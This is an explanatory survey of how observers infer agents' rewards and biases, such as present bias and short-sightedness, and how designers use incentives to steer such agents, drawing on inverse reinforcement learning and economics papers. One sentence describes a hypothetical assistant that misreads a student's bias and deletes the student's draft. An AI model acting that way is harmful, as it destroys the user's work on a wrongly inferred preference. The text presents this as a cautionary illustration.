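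Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the solution is to make assumptions. People infer each other's wishes all the time, and their judgements often match, so they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues try to find out how few assumptions are needed. They first assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This does not rule out the explanation with reversed signs, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks.

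An observer who can look inside the agent has more evidence about its rewards and biases than behaviour alone provides. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems so confident. If Alice were a program, the observer might be able to tell from her code whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but would still have to know what the variables in the code stand for.

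A designer who can offer payments can also learn from how the agent responds, since an agent that goes Left out of fixed habit would ignore them.

### What economists can recover

Economists avoid the impossibility result by assuming that people are rational. Their dynamic discrete choice models infer preferences from sequences of decisions, for example to predict how a lower car tax would affect what people buy. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that economists and machine-learning researchers independently arrived at nearly the same equations.

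Economics and machine learning both use softmax choice, but they can interpret its randomness differently. In the economists' models, someone who usually goes Left and sometimes goes Right always has a good reason, which the observer can't see. An early Bayesian method from machine learning treats the less common choice as an error. The two interpretations fit the data from a single fork equally well, but only the second allows for mistakes that a designer could correct.

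Even if the agent is rational and the observer knows its discount factor and the transition probabilities, its rewards remain ambiguous. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The agent's policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1. An observer can't detect the pseudo-rewards discussed earlier, because they leave a rational agent's behaviour unchanged. This ambiguity remains however much data the observer has, according to a theorem that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes to Magnac and Thesmar and to Cao and colleagues.

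Two agents that behave the same way but have different rewards may act differently once the environment changes. One patient agent may go Right at the fork because the prize is worth 10 to it. Another would also go Right if its rewards were −7 for Left and 0 for Right, which are the rewards that the pseudo-rewards produced in the earlier example. If the designer removes the last step of Right, so that the task ends before the prize, the first agent goes Left to collect 3, while the second still goes Right to avoid losing 7.

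Outside knowledge can supply the 100 missing numbers if it tells the observer the reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction in which Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a story to zero and used this to estimate how much readers valued reading on. Such an assumption is risky because, if it is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while giving the wrong rewards.

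Observing an agent under more varied conditions also helps identify its rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that watching the same agent in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough determines its rewards up to a constant. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) reviews related work that narrows the possible rewards by observing behaviour in several environments or under several discount factors.

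Uncertainty can also make preferences easier to infer, according to *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), which studies one-off choices between two options. For example, a doctor might treat patients only if their chance of disease is above some threshold. If every patient has either a 1% or a 99% chance, the threshold could be almost anywhere in between. Decisions about patients near the threshold reveal how the doctor weighs a missed case against an unnecessary treatment. Under certain conditions, such decisions identify a person's preferences exactly, even if the person does not decide optimally.

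### Identifying the discount factor

If the observer doesn't know the discount factor either, different combinations of reward and discount factor can explain the same behaviour. At the fork, the choices of an agent with consistent discounting depend on $\gamma^2v$, where $v$ is the value of the prize, so an agent with $\gamma=1$ and $v=2$ makes the same choices as one with $\gamma=0.5$ and $v=8$. Economists including Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that behaviour alone cannot determine rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together.

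According to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that an observer can identify the discount factor if the agent has correct beliefs about the transitions and its rewards meet certain restrictions. The fork shows why restrictions help. Suppose the observer knows that $\beta=1$, that Left is worth 3, and that the prize is worth the same to the agent whenever it arrives. The agent goes Right 55% of the time when the prize is two steps away and 39% of the time when it is three steps away. From the softmax formula, the discounted prize is worth about 3.20 in the first case and 2.55 in the second. Their ratio gives $\gamma\approx0.8$, so the prize is worth about 5 before discounting.

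A third delay would test whether the agent discounts consistently. If it does, each extra step multiplies the value of the prize by the same factor. For the hyperbolic agent with $k=2$, the factor is 0.6 when the delay grows from one step to two, but 0.71 when it grows from two to three.

Some comparisons don't determine a unique discount factor $\gamma$. An option that gives a reward of $10$ after one step and $-10$ after two is worth $10(\gamma-\gamma^2)$ to the agent, which is 1.6 for both $\gamma=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.2$.

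Another approach is to observe several agents who want the same thing but differ in patience. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, give the example of intensive care teams that take patients off ventilators more or less aggressively. They infer one shared reward function and a separate discount factor for each team. An obvious extension of an older method fails because it can assign the same discount factor to teams that behave differently, so they require the inferred factors to explain the differences.

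In their tests with more than two agents, only a small range of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit, so the data largely determined both the discount factors and the reward function. This result assumes that the agents have the same goals. If two teams disagreed about what is good for the patient, the method could wrongly attribute the disagreement to different discount factors.

### Inferring rewards and biases together

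Like De Peuter and Kaski's assistant, an observer who suspects a bias but doesn't know its strength can keep probabilities over combinations of rewards and biases, and update them as she watches. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this in three steps:

1. List the possible agents. Each has its own values, beliefs about the world, discount rate $k$ and amount of noise, and is either consistent, naive or sophisticated.
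2. For each possible agent, work out how it would plan and how likely it would be to take the observed actions.
3. Multiply this likelihood by the agent's prior probability, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the three agents from the table are equally likely at first, and all choose with $\beta=1$. The observer then sees what the hyperbolic agent would most often do at the original fork and in the two tests:

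| Observation | Short-sighted | Hyperbolic | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at the original fork | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| Then Right, with the prize one step closer | 60% | 27% | 12% |
| Then Right, with Left reduced to 1.5 | 31% | 47% | 22% |

These observations would have identified the agent as hyperbolic if there were no noise, but with noise the hyperbolic agent is only the most likely of the three candidates, and the observer needs to repeat the tests. The consistent discounter with $\gamma=0.45$ would fit even better, but the observer gives it zero probability because it isn't one of the candidates.

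In Evans and colleagues' examples, an agent walks through a small town looking for somewhere to eat. In one, it sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Either its choices are very noisy or it is a naive hyperbolic discounter. If it is naive, it must prefer the café to the doughnuts, since it set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the shop as it passed. In another, the agent takes a long detour to the café. It may be avoiding temptation, or it may have been heading for a noodle shop that it didn't know was closed.

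The model can infer that an agent prefers the option it chooses less often. In one set of trips, the agent went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% of the answers (±7 percentage points) favoured the café, which is weak evidence of a majority. Their other experiments support the model more clearly. When people knew that the agent had accurate information and had seen it choose the café before, they rated temptation as the best explanation for its behaviour. Without that background, they more often mentioned false beliefs or different tastes, as the model also predicted. The model's inferences therefore somewhat resemble people's, but the experiments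 can't show that either are correct, because the agents were fictional and had no true preferences.

### Learning the bias from other tasks

Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid listing the possible biases in advance, so they represented the person's planner as a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a policy.

If the observer knows the rewards in some tasks, she first trains the network to reproduce the person's behaviour there. She then fixes the network and adjusts the rewards for each new task until the network's output matches what the person did. If she knows no rewards, she first trains the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Starting from an optimal agent builds in the assumption that people are close to optimal.

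The tests used simulated agents in grid worlds of 14 by 14 squares. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, hyperbolic, overconfident or underconfident, each with and without softmax noise. To score a method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally with the rewards it had inferred and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned:

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
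|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assume softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Assume an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the impossibility result. When nothing favoured sensible planners, the method learned almost nothing about the rewards, although it predicted the agents' actions in new grids better than the other methods did.

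The drawback of learning the planner is that the network only approximates real planning. When the agent was optimal, an exact planning algorithm earned 98% of the maximum and the learned planners about 87%. The exact algorithm also earned 96% with naive hyperbolic agents, even though it incorrectly modelled them as optimal, because these agents usually still ended up at the best square and so revealed where it was. When the same agents also made random errors, the exact algorithm fell to 48%, while the planner learned from known rewards reached 98.5%.

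In some settings, it is realistic to assume that the rewards are known. In a study that Rawat and Rust mention, Anderson and colleagues could safely assume that professional tennis players want to win. They used this to infer what the players believed about how serve direction affected their chances. It is less clear that a bias learned in one task carries over to another. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb in different kinds of task.

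Learning a planner from scratch also takes a lot of data. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a 2015 competition to predict people's choices between gambles. Researchers had 90 problems to learn from, and psychological models beat standard machine learning. With about 10,000 problems, a neural network did better than every existing theory. A model that combined the classic theories matched the network and needed far less data. The gambles were single choices, so learning how people plan over many steps may well take more data.

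### Inferring how far an agent thinks ahead

A designer may have a good idea of what kind of limitation an agent has without knowing how severe it is. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer how much computation an agent does before it acts. In their first example, an agent in a maze goes to an orange star when both it and a blue star are easy to reach, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to find. Its preference has not changed, so it probably can't search far enough ahead. A hint to turn right at the start might be enough.

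Softmax choice based on the true values of the actions can't explain this, because those values are the same in both mazes. Jacob and colleagues instead let the agent run a planning algorithm for a limited number of steps and choose based on what it has found by then. For each possible limit, they compute how likely the observed actions would be, and then find the rewards and the distribution of limits that fit best. This is fast because planning 20 steps ahead also produces the results for all the shorter limits.

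They simulated five agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. Their method recovered these limits almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves in new situations. A softmax model predicted 20%, and a model with the limit fixed at 20 steps predicted 16%. The simulated agents planned exactly as the method assumed, so this mainly shows that the inference works when its assumptions about planning are correct. Tests on human data are more informative. In chess games and in a game where one player describes a colour to another, the method predicted people's behaviour at least as well as softmax models, and the inferred limits correlated with players' skill.

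### When the assumed bias is wrong

An observer who assumes the wrong bias will infer the wrong rewards. If the hyperbolic agent at the fork values the prize at 10, an observer who thinks the agent is patient will conclude that the prize is worth 2. The agent's behaviour at the fork would not reveal the mistake.

How large such errors can become depends on the kind of mistake. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases, if an adversary chooses them, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. They also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

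Both cases can arise with discounting. For a hyperbolic agent, an observer who overestimates $k$ by 10% overestimates the value of a delayed prize by less than 10%, however long the delay. With consistent discounting, an error in $\gamma$ compounds with each step of delay. If the true $\gamma$ is 0.95 and she assumes 0.99, she underestimates the value of a prize 100 steps away by a factor of about 62. If she assumes the agent looks only one step ahead, she can learn nothing about the prize from its choices at the fork.

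An assistant with a wrong model of a person's biases can also mistake a means for an end. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who underestimates the work a paper needs, expects it to take two weeks, works through several nights and still misses the deadline. An assistant that assumes hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

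*Human irrationality* compares how much such errors worsen inference across several simulated biases. Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy led to much worse inferences than using the correct model. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep her initial guess about the rewards.

### Why a known bias can help

The same study found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, if the observer models the bias correctly. In one example, two rewards lie close to a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the observer can't tell which one that is. An optimist underestimates the danger and heads for the reward they value more.

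Present bias can be informative in the same way. A patient agent that goes Right at the fork reveals only that the prize is worth more than 3 to it. Suppose instead that the observer knows the agent is a naive hyperbolic discounter with $k=2$. One step before the fork, she sees that it plans to go Right, but at the fork it goes Left. The plan implies that $v/7 > 1$ and the switch implies that $v/5 < 3$, so the prize is worth between 7 and 15. If $k$ is actually 3, the same behaviour is consistent with any value between 7.5 and 21, and an observer who assumes $k=2$ would wrongly rule out a prize worth 18.

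## Theory: learning about the agent by changing its incentives

A designer who watches an agent go Left at the fork can't tell whether it is short-sighted, present-biased or uninterested in the prize. She can learn more by finding out how much she has to pay it to go Right. These experiments cost money, and the agent may keep choosing badly while she runs them.

### Two payments that separate three agents

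The three agents from the previous section need different payments to go Right, and the designer can find the amounts by experiment. She adds a payment to Right's first step and raises it until the agent switches. She then repeats this with a payment on the last step, which she announces in advance.

| Agent | Switches for a payment on the first step of | Switches for a payment on the last step of | Implied weight on a reward two steps away | Implied value of the prize |
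|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, τ = 1 | 3 | no amount | 0 | unknown |
| Hyperbolic, k = 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Patient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent counts the first payment in full, so it equals the gap between what Left and Right seem worth to the agent. The second payment has to close the same gap after discounting. Dividing the first payment by the second therefore gives the weight $d(2)$, whatever the prize is worth. If the designer also knows that Left is worth 3, she can work out the value of the prize. The hyperbolic agent sees Right as worth $3-1=2$, so the prize is worth $2/0.2=10$.

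The payment on the last step would separate all three agents by itself if she could offer any amount. But if she can't go above 4, the short-sighted and hyperbolic agents both refuse it, and she needs the first test to tell them apart. The consistent discounter with $\gamma\approx0.45$ and a prize of 10 switches at 1 and 5, just as the hyperbolic agent does. A third test, with a payment on the second step, would separate these two, because the hyperbolic agent switches at 3 and the consistent one at about 2.2.

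Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result still applies to these tests, because they assume that the agent wants the money and discounts it like any other reward. The designer pays nothing when the agent refuses an offer, but each time the agent goes Left, the designer gets 3 when she could have had 10.

### Active indirect elicitation

In a larger MDP, every state may have an unknown reward, and testing them one at a time would take too long. The method that Zhang and Parkes call active indirect elicitation tests a whole reward function at once. It suits a designer who has a target policy in mind and knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor:

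1. Observe the agent's policy without incentives, and keep only the reward functions that would make this policy optimal. Discard any for which she could not afford to induce the target policy.
2. Guess one of the remaining reward functions.
3. Compute incentives that would induce the target policy if the guess were right, using the linear program described earlier.
4. Offer these incentives and observe the agent's new policy $\pi'$. If it is the target policy, stop.
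5. Otherwise, keep only the reward functions that would make $\pi'$ optimal under the incentives, and return to step 2.

Steps 1 and 5 use the same optimality condition as the linear program, but treat the agent's rewards as unknowns. If no reward function remains, the algorithm reports that she can't induce the target policy within her budget.

At the fork, suppose the designer knows that the agent is patient but not that the prize is worth 0.5 to it. The agent goes Left, so the prize is worth at most 3. She guesses 1.5 and offers slightly more than 1.5 for going Right. The agent refuses, so the prize must be worth less than 1.5. She guesses 0.75 and offers 2.25, which the agent also refuses. Her next guess is 0.375, and the agent accepts the offer of 2.625. Her offer is 0.125 more than necessary, and she still knows only that the prize is worth between 0.375 and 0.75, but the agent goes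 Right.

The number of rounds depends on how she guesses. Any guess works eventually, because each failure rules out a small region around it. The guarantee is much better if she always picks the centroid, the centre of mass of the remaining set. Each failure then removes at least $1/e$ of the set's volume, or about 37%. The number of rounds is at most

$$|S|\,\log_b\frac{R_{\max}}{\delta},\qquad b=\frac{1}{1-1/e}\approx1.58,\qquad \delta=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma},$$

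where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\varepsilon$ is the margin by which the agent must prefer the target policy. The bound is logarithmic in the number of small cubes of side $\delta$ that would fill the space of reward functions. For 100 states, $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about 1,130 rounds, far more than a health app could use to adapt to one patient. In a simulated advertising network with up to 100 states, Zhang and Parkes needed only about 10 rounds on average. They replaced the centroid, which is very hard to compute exactly, with a guess from a linear program that stays far from the edges of the remaining set.

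Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves logarithmic convergence with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. They also extend the method to designers who see only part of the agent's behaviour. In their more general framework, Zhang, Chen and Parkes list what such a guarantee requires:

- The agent's way of making decisions is fixed, and the designer knows it apart from some unknown parameters.
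- Small errors in the guessed parameters would not change the agent's response.
- The set of remaining parameters is convex, meaning that anything halfway between two members is also a member.
- The designer can compute a plane that separates a failed guess from the parameters that remain.

Convexity can fail if the designer wants the best policy she can induce within her budget instead of one particular policy, because the target then depends on the agent's reward function. Even if the agent does what she predicted, another policy might have been better. In Zhang and Parkes's method for this case, she records the best result so far and considers only reward functions under which she could improve on it. They prove only a much weaker bound, but the method took very few rounds in their tests.

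None of these bounds limits the total extra reward the designer gives out while learning. The budget only limits the extra reward the agent would collect under the target policy, so a failed round can exceed the budget if the agent collects more by following a different policy.

### What happens if the agent is biased

Steps 1 and 5 assume that the agent acts optimally for its reward function, so they can eliminate the true reward function if the agent is biased. Suppose the hyperbolic agent with $k=2$ values the prize at 10, and the designer uses the method believing that the agent is patient. As soon as she sees it go Left, she wrongly concludes that it values the prize at 3 or less.

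If she pays on Right's first step, this mistake does no harm. Her first offer is about 1.5, the agent needs only 1, and it goes Right. If she can pay only on the last step, the agent refuses 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, and each refusal lowers her estimate of the prize. Even an offer of 3 would fail, because the agent would then value Right at $13/5=2.6$. If she assumes that the prize can't have a negative value, she runs out of candidate values and concludes that no affordable incentive exists, although 5 would have worked. If she allows negative values, she eventually offers 5 and succeeds, believing that the agent values the prize at about −2.

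Zhang and Parkes expect mild departures from rationality to cause no major problems, but this departure reverses the sign of the inferred reward. A designer who runs out of candidates should therefore consider that her model of the agent may be wrong before concluding that the agent can't be influenced. Offering incentives in two places makes the error easier to detect, because a patient agent that switched for an incentive of 1 on the first step would also switch for 1 on the last.

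Since the general framework works with any known way of making decisions, the designer can include the bias among the unknown parameters. However, she may lose the logarithmic guarantee, because the agents that respond in the same way may not form a convex set. For example, an agent with $\gamma=1$ and a prize of 2 goes Left, as does one with $\gamma=0.5$ and a prize of 11, but an agent halfway between them, with $\gamma=0.75$ and a prize of 6.5, values Right at about 3.66 and goes Right. The method still ends after finitely many rounds if the agent's responses are robust to small errors, but the bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters.

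### A short list of possible agents

A designer often has some idea of the agent's type. A retailer, for example, may be able to sort customers into a few types from past purchases. In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (Savas, Gupta and Topcu, 2020), the designer has a finite list of reward functions, one of which is the agent's. She offers payments over time, with no budget limit. She wants to maximize the probability that the agent reaches a target state, whatever its type, and to keep the expected cost low for the most expensive type. The agent considers only its immediate reward.

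Learning the type can reduce this worst-case cost. Suppose a shopper has to make two purchases and can be offered another discount after refusing one. Type A needs a discount of 3 on the first purchase and 1 on the second, while type B needs 1 and then 3. A retailer who fixes her offers in advance has to offer 3 both times, for a total of 6. If she first offers 1 instead, she learns the shopper's type, because type B accepts and type A refuses. She then raises the offer to 3 for type A, and on the second purchase she offers each type only the discount it needs. She pays 4 in either case, and exploring leads to at most one refused offer.

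Planning such offers is much harder in general, because the best offer can depend on everything the agent has accepted or refused. Savas and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. It contains NP, so a fast method for this problem would be even more surprising than one for an NP-hard problem. The problem is NP-complete if the designer's offers may depend only on the current state, and she can solve it in polynomial time if she knows the agent's type.

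The problem is also easy when one type always demands at least as much as any other. If the designer pays on Right's first step, the short-sighted agent is that type among the three at the fork. The designer then offers 3 to everyone, and nothing she could learn would reduce the worst-case cost. The hyperbolic and patient agents also get 3, although they would have accepted 1.

### When a test is worth its cost

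Exploration is worth more to a designer who cares about average cost and will interact with the same agent many times. *Incentive Decision Processes* (Reddi and Brunskill, 2012) gives the example of a landlord who pays for a tenant's heating and can offer the tenant money to lower the thermostat. The tenant accepts any offer at or above a fixed amount, which the landlord doesn't know.

Suppose the warm setting costs the landlord 10 a day and the cool one 4. There is a 20% chance that the tenant's price for the cool setting is 1 a day and an 80% chance that it is 4. Offering 4 always works and costs the landlord 8 a day in total. Offering 1 first reduces the daily cost to 5 if the tenant accepts, but costs 10 that day if the tenant refuses.

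| Days remaining | Offer 4 from the start | Try 1 first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 24 | 23.8 |
| 10 | 80 | 75.6 |

The landlord should therefore test the lower offer only if at least three days remain.

With many possible prices, she has to track what she learns from each answer. An acceptance lowers the highest price the tenant might have, and a refusal raises the lowest. Reddi and Brunskill show that if there is only one alternative to the tenant's usual setting, these two limits are all she needs to remember. With $K$ possible payments there are at most about $K^2$ pairs of limits, so she can compute the best plan in time proportional to $K^3$.

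With $N$ alternatives, the number of states can grow as fast as $K^{2N}$. Their approximate method finds the tenant's price for one alternative before moving on to the next. In simulations with three alternatives and five payments, it did as well as the exact method. A greedy landlord who minimised each day's expected cost did well over short periods but did worse over longer ones. A landlord who identified every price first did badly over short periods because little time was left to use the information.

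### Noisy choices as a source of information

A perfectly consistent agent's choice shows only whether an offer is above or below the minimum it would accept, while a softmax agent's choice frequencies also show by how much. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) uses these frequencies to learn the preferences of a follower who sees the leader's strategy and responds by softmax choice. If the leader has $m$ actions and can observe the follower's exact choice probabilities, she needs only $m$ tests, however many actions the follower has. With a perfectly rational follower, earlier methods can need exponentially many tests.

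It can be important to learn the value of actions that a rational follower would never take. In one of their examples, the follower always slightly prefers its second action, by 1 to 0.9:

| Leader's action | Leader's payoff if the follower takes its first action | Leader's payoff if it takes its second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.9 |
| Second | −99 | 1.1 |

Against a rational follower, the leader should choose her second action, which gives her 1.1. But a softmax follower with $\beta=8$, which is within the range found in experiments with people, takes its first action 31% of the time. The leader's second action then gives her about −30 on average, while her first gives about 32.

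In practice the leader sees single choices and has to estimate the probabilities. The number of observations she needs is then proportional to

$$\frac{m\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of follower actions, $\epsilon$ is the allowed error, scaled by $\beta$, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure and $\rho$ is the probability of the follower's rarest response. As the follower becomes more rational, $\rho$ shrinks and learning slows down. At the fork, the short-sighted agent goes Right about once in 21 choices at $\beta=1$ but only once in 8,100 at $\beta=3$. Wu and colleagues deal with this by changing the leader's strategy whenever the follower almost always responds in the same way. A designer who can pay would similarly raise her offer until the agent sometimes accepts.

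They assume that the leader knows $\beta$. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), the leader also needs $\beta$ and the follower's costs to compute her best strategy. A designer who can pay the agent could estimate $\beta$ from two offers. If an agent goes Right 4.7% of the time without payment and 26.9% of the time for a payment of 2, its log-odds of going Right rise from −3 to −1. That is a rise of 1 per unit of payment, so $\beta=1$. The log-odds would reach zero at a payment of 3, which is the agent's price.

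Noise helps less when the designer can vary the payment freely. If a consistent agent's price is between 0 and 4, five offers can narrow it to a range of 0.125. For a noisy agent with $\beta=1$, estimating the gap from choice frequencies with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 choices even in the best case, when the agent chooses each side half the time. Some of Wu and colleagues' simulations used ten million responses. Wu and colleagues suggest observing a whole population, which makes such numbers more realistic for a large website. But the frequencies then also reflect differences between people, which the formula would treat as noise.

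### Groups of agents that are still learning

All these agents respond to the current payment, but agents that learn from experience also respond to past payments. An agent that has recently earned a lot by going Right may keep doing so after the designer stops paying, so she can't simply search for the payment at which it switches.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) solves this problem for no-regret learners. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always taking the single best action. A no-regret learner's average regret approaches zero over time. It therefore can't have a lasting bias, because an agent that keeps taking 3 at the fork when it could have had 10 adds 7 to its regret every time.

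The designer starts by paying the same for every action. After each round, she lowers the payment for the action the agent just took and raises the others, keeping their sum constant. The agent shifts towards the better-paid actions and the payments adjust in response, until on average all actions are equally attractive. If the agent gets 3 more from Left than from Right before payments, the average payment for Right ends up 3 higher than for Left. The designer learns only these differences, which are all that matter for the agent's choices.

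She needs about four times as many rounds to halve the error, and no method can avoid this. The total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With several agents, she studies one at a time while paying the others to keep their actions fixed, and repeats this for every combination of the others' actions. Ten agents with two actions each require 5,120 such experiments. She can then steer the group towards the best outcome that her payments can sustain. Her average shortfall from that outcome, including the cost of learning, falls in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

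Counting every combination is impossible for a population as large as a city's drivers. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) treats such a population as a mean-field game, in which each agent's reward depends on what share of the others is in each state and takes each action. The designer knows neither the agents' rewards nor the transition probabilities. She picks the most favourable model consistent with her data and pays the agents to follow the policy that would be best under it. She gets a good outcome if the model is right, and otherwise learns from the agents' behaviour where it is wrong. She changes the target policy only when some action's visit count has doubled, so that the agents have time to adapt.

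If the agents have no rewards of their own, both the average payment and the average shortfall approach zero. Otherwise, the designer may have to keep paying. Widmer and colleagues compare her spending with a baseline that raises every action to the highest possible reward, and prove that the average excess over this baseline approaches zero. The baseline can be expensive. If short-sighted agents get 3 from Left and nothing from Right, and the highest possible reward is 10, the baseline pays 7 for Left and 10 for Right, although paying 3 for Right alone would make the two actions equally rewarding. Widmer and colleagues note that cheaper baselines may exist. They also assume that the designer sees noisy samples of the agents' own rewards, which is plausible for travel times but not for private preferences.

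*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) studies agents whose learning depends only on their current behaviour and rewards. It presents algorithms for different degrees of uncertainty and leaves budget limits to future work.

### Agents that hide their preferences

An agent that knows the designer is studying it may refuse a good offer to get a better one. Suppose the landlord's tenant would accept 1 but knows that a refusal will raise the offer to 4. The tenant gains 3 on every later day by refusing on the first. Tenants with either price now refuse the first offer, so the landlord learns nothing from the test and loses 2 compared with offering 4 from the start. Reddi and Brunskill prove that policies that raise the offer after a refusal and lower it after an acceptance get truthful answers in a single round but not always over longer periods.

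They defend their simpler model by pointing to people who don't know their own preferences or won't admit them, for example about exercise or healthy food. Such people are unlikely to bargain strategically. Present bias also makes concealment less attractive. Suppose a tenant with a price of 1 is offered 2. By refusing, the tenant gives up a gain of 1 today for an extra 2 on each later day. With two days in total, a patient tenant refuses, but a hyperbolic one with $k=2$ values tomorrow's extra 2 at only 0.67 and accepts. With three days, the hyperbolic tenant refuses too.

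Zhang, Chen and Parkes argue that a strategic agent may still end up following the designer's target policy. They assume that the designer doesn't care what the incentives cost and that the agent prefers any incentives to none. If the agent's behaviour fits no reward function under which the designer could afford to induce the target policy, she gives up and the incentives stop. A sufficiently patient agent will therefore eventually follow the target policy to keep the incentives, though it can make her pay more than necessary along the way.

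The no-regret condition limits concealment in a different way, because an agent that keeps refusing profitable offers builds up regret. It can hide its preferences only as much as its allowed regret permits, and Zhang and colleagues' bounds already include that regret, even if the agents coordinate. But an agent willing to lose now to get larger payments later may not satisfy the condition.

A designer who deals with many people can remove the motive to refuse a good offer in hope of a better one by testing offers on some people and using the results only to set offers for the others. Someone who refuses a good offer then loses it and raises only other people's payments. The results are useful only if the two groups have similar preferences.

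## Simulations: how well computed interventions work, and what a wrong model costs

Yu and Ho proved that a designer who ignores an agent's short-sightedness can lose almost everything in the worst case. Simulations show how well she does in more ordinary environments, and how much of the loss she can recover with a limited budget.

### Biased agents on random grids

For *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, Yu and Ho generated 1,000 grids of 10 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the middle and makes 20 moves. Each move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and to a random neighbouring square otherwise. Most rewards are random numbers between 0 and 0.5. One block of four squares gives 0.5 more. One to three other blocks are better than their surroundings but worse than that block, so an agent can easily settle in the wrong place.

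In the first simulations, the agent had the same rewards as the designer, so a rational agent would have needed no help, and any shortfall in the designer's payoff came from the agent's bias. The payoff fell significantly when the bias was strong, and came closer to the optimum as $\tau$ rose from 0 to 9 or $k$ fell from 10 to 0.1.

The layout of the grids explains much of this. If the best block is equally likely to be anywhere, it is three or more moves from the start in about 70% of grids. An agent with $\tau=2$ counts only the present reward and the next two, so in those grids it ignores the best block when it sets out. A hyperbolic agent considers the block but may give it little weight. If the agent could reach the block in five moves and then earn an extra 0.5 at each of the 15 remaining steps, the gain of 7.5 would seem worth about 0.66 at the start with $k=1$, but only 0.07 with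 $k=10$. Immediate rewards differ by up to 0.5, so the agent with $k=10$ will usually choose the larger immediate reward instead.

These payoffs also measure how much a designer loses by using a wrong model. A designer who believed the agent was rational would see nothing to correct and leave the grid alone, so she would get the same payoff as if the agent were unaided.

Yu and Ho then computed interventions for short-sighted agents with $\tau$ of 0, 1 and 2 and hyperbolic agents with $k$ of 1 and 10. They set $\beta=3$ in the softmax approximation and confirmed in further simulations that a small $\beta$ was enough to come close to the true optimum. The designer's payoff recovered as her budget grew, whether she modified rewards or nudged actions. They tested budgets of up to twice the optimal payoff for reward modification, but only up to a fifth of it for nudges.

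In these tests, the designer knew each agent's rewards and bias. In an additional simulation where the designer knew neither, Yu and Ho combined their method with existing inverse reinforcement learning algorithms. A designer who infers rewards and bias this way still faces the ambiguities described earlier.

### Why nudges look cheaper

Yu and Ho say nudges seem more cost-efficient than reward modification, but the two methods have different kinds of budget. The reward modification budget limits the total change to the reward table, and the nudge budget limits the designer's expected payments.

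Suppose the agent visits the same square ten times in one run and takes the same action each time. Raising the reward for that action by 0.1 uses 0.1 of the reward-modification budget, although the agent collects an extra 1 in total. A nudge of 0.1 on each visit uses 1 of the nudge budget, so reward modification looks ten times cheaper even though the payments are the same. Added rewards that the agent never collects cause the opposite error, because they use budget but the designer never pays them. Lowering a reward also uses budget, even if it saves the designer money.

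The number of agents also matters, as Yu and Ho point out, because one redesign may serve many of them. If reward modification needed ten times the budget but was a one-off expense, it would be cheaper for eleven or more agents. The expense may be one-off for a website's badge system, but not if each agent collects the new rewards in cash.

### When the agent wants something else

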